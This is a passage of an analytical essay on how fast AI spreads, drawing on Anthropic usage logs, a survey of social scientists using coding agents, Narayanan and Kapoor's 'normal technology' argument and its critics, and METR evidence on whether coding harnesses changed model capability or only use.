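AI companies can study use through their own records, which don't depend on people's memory or how they interpret a survey question. In Anthropic's 2025 logs, 36 percent of use on the company's chat site involved coding, compared with 44 percent of requests through its programming interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Businesses using the interface were also more likely than chat users to hand over a whole task instead of working through it with the model.

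Logs count requests, though, and a coding agent can send hundreds of them on a single job. A few thousand programmers with agents can therefore send more requests than a much larger number of people who ask one question a day. Claude's customers are also unusually interested in programming. The logs are good evidence that coding is the main use of the newest models, but they can't show what share of people use AI for coding.

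Anthropic also surveyed Claude users, and about 26 percent expected AI to take over most of their work within a year, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. The survey asked about separate tasks, such as writing a text, but The Decoder notes that a job also involves passing knowledge from one task to the next. Current Claude users are likely to be more optimistic than people who tried it and stopped.

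### Having access and using the newest tools

Few surveys distinguish people who have tried AI from people who regularly use its newest capabilities. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) makes this distinction, using a February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 social scientists who work with quantitative data. This group should find the newest capabilities useful because a coding agent can take a dataset, write and run the analysis, interpret the results and try again.

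In the survey, 81 percent of respondents said they had previously used generative AI models to aid their research. Only 20 percent of all respondents used a command-line coding assistant, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, more than once a week, two months after a burst of public discussion about Claude Code.

The gap exists partly because one question covered any past use and the other covered only weekly use. The second question also excluded people who ran agents only through desktop apps. The sample probably overstates both kinds of use, because the researchers recruited people for a study that offered free access to a premium Claude plan. Probably fewer than 20 percent of all quantitative social scientists used coding agents every week.

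Use of coding agents varied widely by field. Thirty-nine percent of economists used them, compared with 25 percent of political scientists, 6 percent of public health researchers and 4 percent of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used them, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. People with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as people with typically female names, and the difference remained when comparing people in the same field and at the same career stage.

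Neither capability nor price can explain the differences, because all of these people could buy the same agents at the same price in the same month. Anthropic suggests that junior researchers do more of the coding themselves, know the technology better and are under more pressure to publish. Some of the variation between fields may also exist because coding agents can do more of the work in some fields than in others.

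| Survey | People or businesses | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 17–20% |
| Ramp, January 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's spending data | Paying for AI | 46.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, August 2025 | US working-age adults | Generative AI at work or outside it | About 55% |
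| Anthropic, February–March 2026 | Quantitative social scientists | Ever used AI in research | 81% |
| Anthropic, February–March 2026 | Quantitative social scientists | Command-line coding assistant more than once a week | 20% |

It isn't yet clear how much the agents help those who use them. Compared with others in the same field and at the same career stage, users had posted about 75 percent more working papers in the previous six months and started about 10 percent more empirical projects. They had not submitted more papers to journals. The agents may have raised users' output, or the most productive researchers may have been the first to try them. Anthropic is running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which should help separate the two explanations.

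### The case that organizations set the pace

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such gaps are normal and will last. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say better models don't automatically speed up adoption, because people and organizations also have to change how they work. The classic example is the electrification of factories. Replacing steam engines with electric motors brought little benefit until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity, which took decades.

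"AI as Normal Technology" predicts the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a tool from the medical software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Hospitals that have been through this will want long trials of the next tool, however good the model is.

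*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) summarizes part of its argument as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but it can't make them use it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took another year to reach 200 million. That slowdown didn't last, since the service now has 1.2 billion weekly users. Their evidence on reasoning models is stronger, because nearly all ChatGPT users went almost a year without using this major advance, even though they could select it from a menu.

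The guide also explains why AI can seem to spread faster than it does. People who got the internet in the 1990s waited years for computers to become affordable, and many learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI capabilities reach everyone's screen at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They usually decide not to, but having to decide makes the change feel rapid.

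The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that total can mislead because it includes software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applied the argument to software engineering, where AI has spread fastest. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the coding, but he estimates that coding was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would get 1.5 times as much done. The gain would be larger if AI also helped with planning and testing, which seems likely for at least some of that work.

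Narayanan also thinks that agents have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, in which case an office can automate those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. It would then complete a daily task without failure for a five-day working week only 17 percent of the time, and someone would have to check everything.

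By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had shifted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects. They now want researchers to study each obstacle and perhaps remove it. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, researchers should ask how to make trials faster instead of just citing them as a reason for slow progress. The 2025 guide said the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but they now take that possibility more seriously.

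### Whether agents can skip the wait

Critics reply that this history is about tools, and that a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't need people to learn a tool or redesign their work. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims in the Knight essay, starting with slow diffusion. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, earlier described a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could take on much like a new colleague. It would read the company's documents, join its message channels and use the same software as everyone else.

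Aschenbrenner concluded that the economic value of AI could jump even if its capabilities improved smoothly. Fitting a limited model into a business takes a lot of tedious work, so many companies may not finish before the drop-in worker arrives. They would then go from using hardly any AI to using very capable AI. Christiano allowed for the same pattern in AI research, with a postponed gain arriving all at once.

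Personal agents are a partial test of this reply. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would change Narayanan's mind. Cotra asked about a general-purpose assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send email and book flights well enough that people would want it. Narayanan said this would be "a big shift". He listed obstacles such as unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email trick the agent. He said he would significantly revise his view if developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application.

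Dots fit much of this description, and they arrived in time. According to iAfrica, they can draft emails, book restaurants, order groceries and use more than 10,000 plugins that connect them to other companies' software. The plugins support the critics' point that agents move the work of adaptation away from the user, since a software company can build one connection for all its customers. But somebody still has to build each connection, and users have to connect their accounts and decide what the agent may buy. OpenAI has also added a view where users can watch the agent's tasks and stop them.

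Nobody has published evidence that Dots are reliable enough to meet Narayanan's test. In July, Narayanan's view was that an agent could have any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent that orders the wrong groceries is still useful, but one that sends a client the wrong contract may not be. Agents will therefore probably spread first among individuals with low-stakes errands, and more slowly in organizations that have to answer for the results.

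In the survey of social scientists, most researchers had not started using a coding agent, although many could do so without asking anyone's permission. Slow organizations therefore can't fully explain the delay, and individual habits and skills matter too. Still, 39 percent of economists were using such a tool every week within about a year of its release, which is fast by historical standards, even allowing for a sample that favours enthusiasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up well for the economy as a whole, but less well for people who can decide for themselves how they work.

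### When a product looks like a jump

A new product can make an existing capability look like a sudden advance. ChatGPT is the best-known example. OpenAI released it in November 2022 but had finished training the underlying family of models early that year, and developers could already use close relatives of ChatGPT through a programming interface. The main change in November was that anyone could type a question into a free web page and get a conversational answer.

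GPT-5 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Its ECI score was on trend, and people who had followed each new release saw only a small improvement. But a free user who had never selected a reasoning model received nearly a year of progress in one update.

The change many programmers noticed in late 2025 is a harder case. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that AI's programming ability changed dramatically between April and December 2025. It attributes much of the change to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models. Both are harnesses, software that gives a model tools, shows it the relevant files and feeds the results of each step back to it. Many people described November 2025 as a step change because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code at about the same time.

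The post originally criticized METR for underestimating what models could do by testing them only in its own harness. A commenter pointed out that METR had also tried Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference. The post now includes a correction, and a METR employee confirmed the result in the comments.

This is good evidence that the products didn't make the models much more capable, at least on METR's tasks. METR's time horizons are broadly consistent with this. The longest horizon slightly more than tripled between OpenAI's o3 in April and Opus 4.5 in November, as expected from METR's recent doubling time, so the models improved substantially without help from either product. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 was no better than GPT-5.

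The test has limits, however. According to the blog post, METR's confidence intervals are too wide to separate models that programmers can easily tell apart. The METR employee replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model in the same way. For example, if the collection contains unusually easy long tasks, all the horizons will be too long, but the comparison between two models will change much less. The same should be true of a comparison between two harnesses. Still, only the harder tasks can reveal a difference, because the best models pass nearly all the short ones with any harness. Opus 4.6 solved 98 percent of the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes.

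Other tests have found larger effects. One commenter noted that scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, vary a good deal with the harness, and that the coding company Cognition has seen the same. METR's tasks may be unusual because they are self-contained and the model works alone. If a harness mainly helps a programmer watch the work, correct a misunderstanding early or use the agent on a large existing project, these tasks won't measure that benefit.

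Part of what people noticed may have come from steady improvement crossing a threshold of usefulness. On METR's average curve, going from o3's horizon to Opus 4.5's raises the chance of success on a two-hour task from about 44 percent to 68 percent. A programmer who used to find it quicker to do such a task alone might now routinely hand it to a model. Easier products would encourage more people to discover this at the same time. In a 2026 update to its forecasts, the AI Futures Project describes rapid but continued growth in METR's time horizons and suggests that the real-world shift may have been bigger, as coding agents "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

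The coding products therefore probably explain more of the sudden change in use than of the change in capability. To measure the products' contribution, researchers could randomly assign programmers to the April or November model, and to a basic harness or the latest version of Claude Code. If the new model produced most of the gain in either harness, the products would have contributed little. Anthropic's experiment with social scientists won't separate the two effects, because researchers who get access receive the model and the product together.
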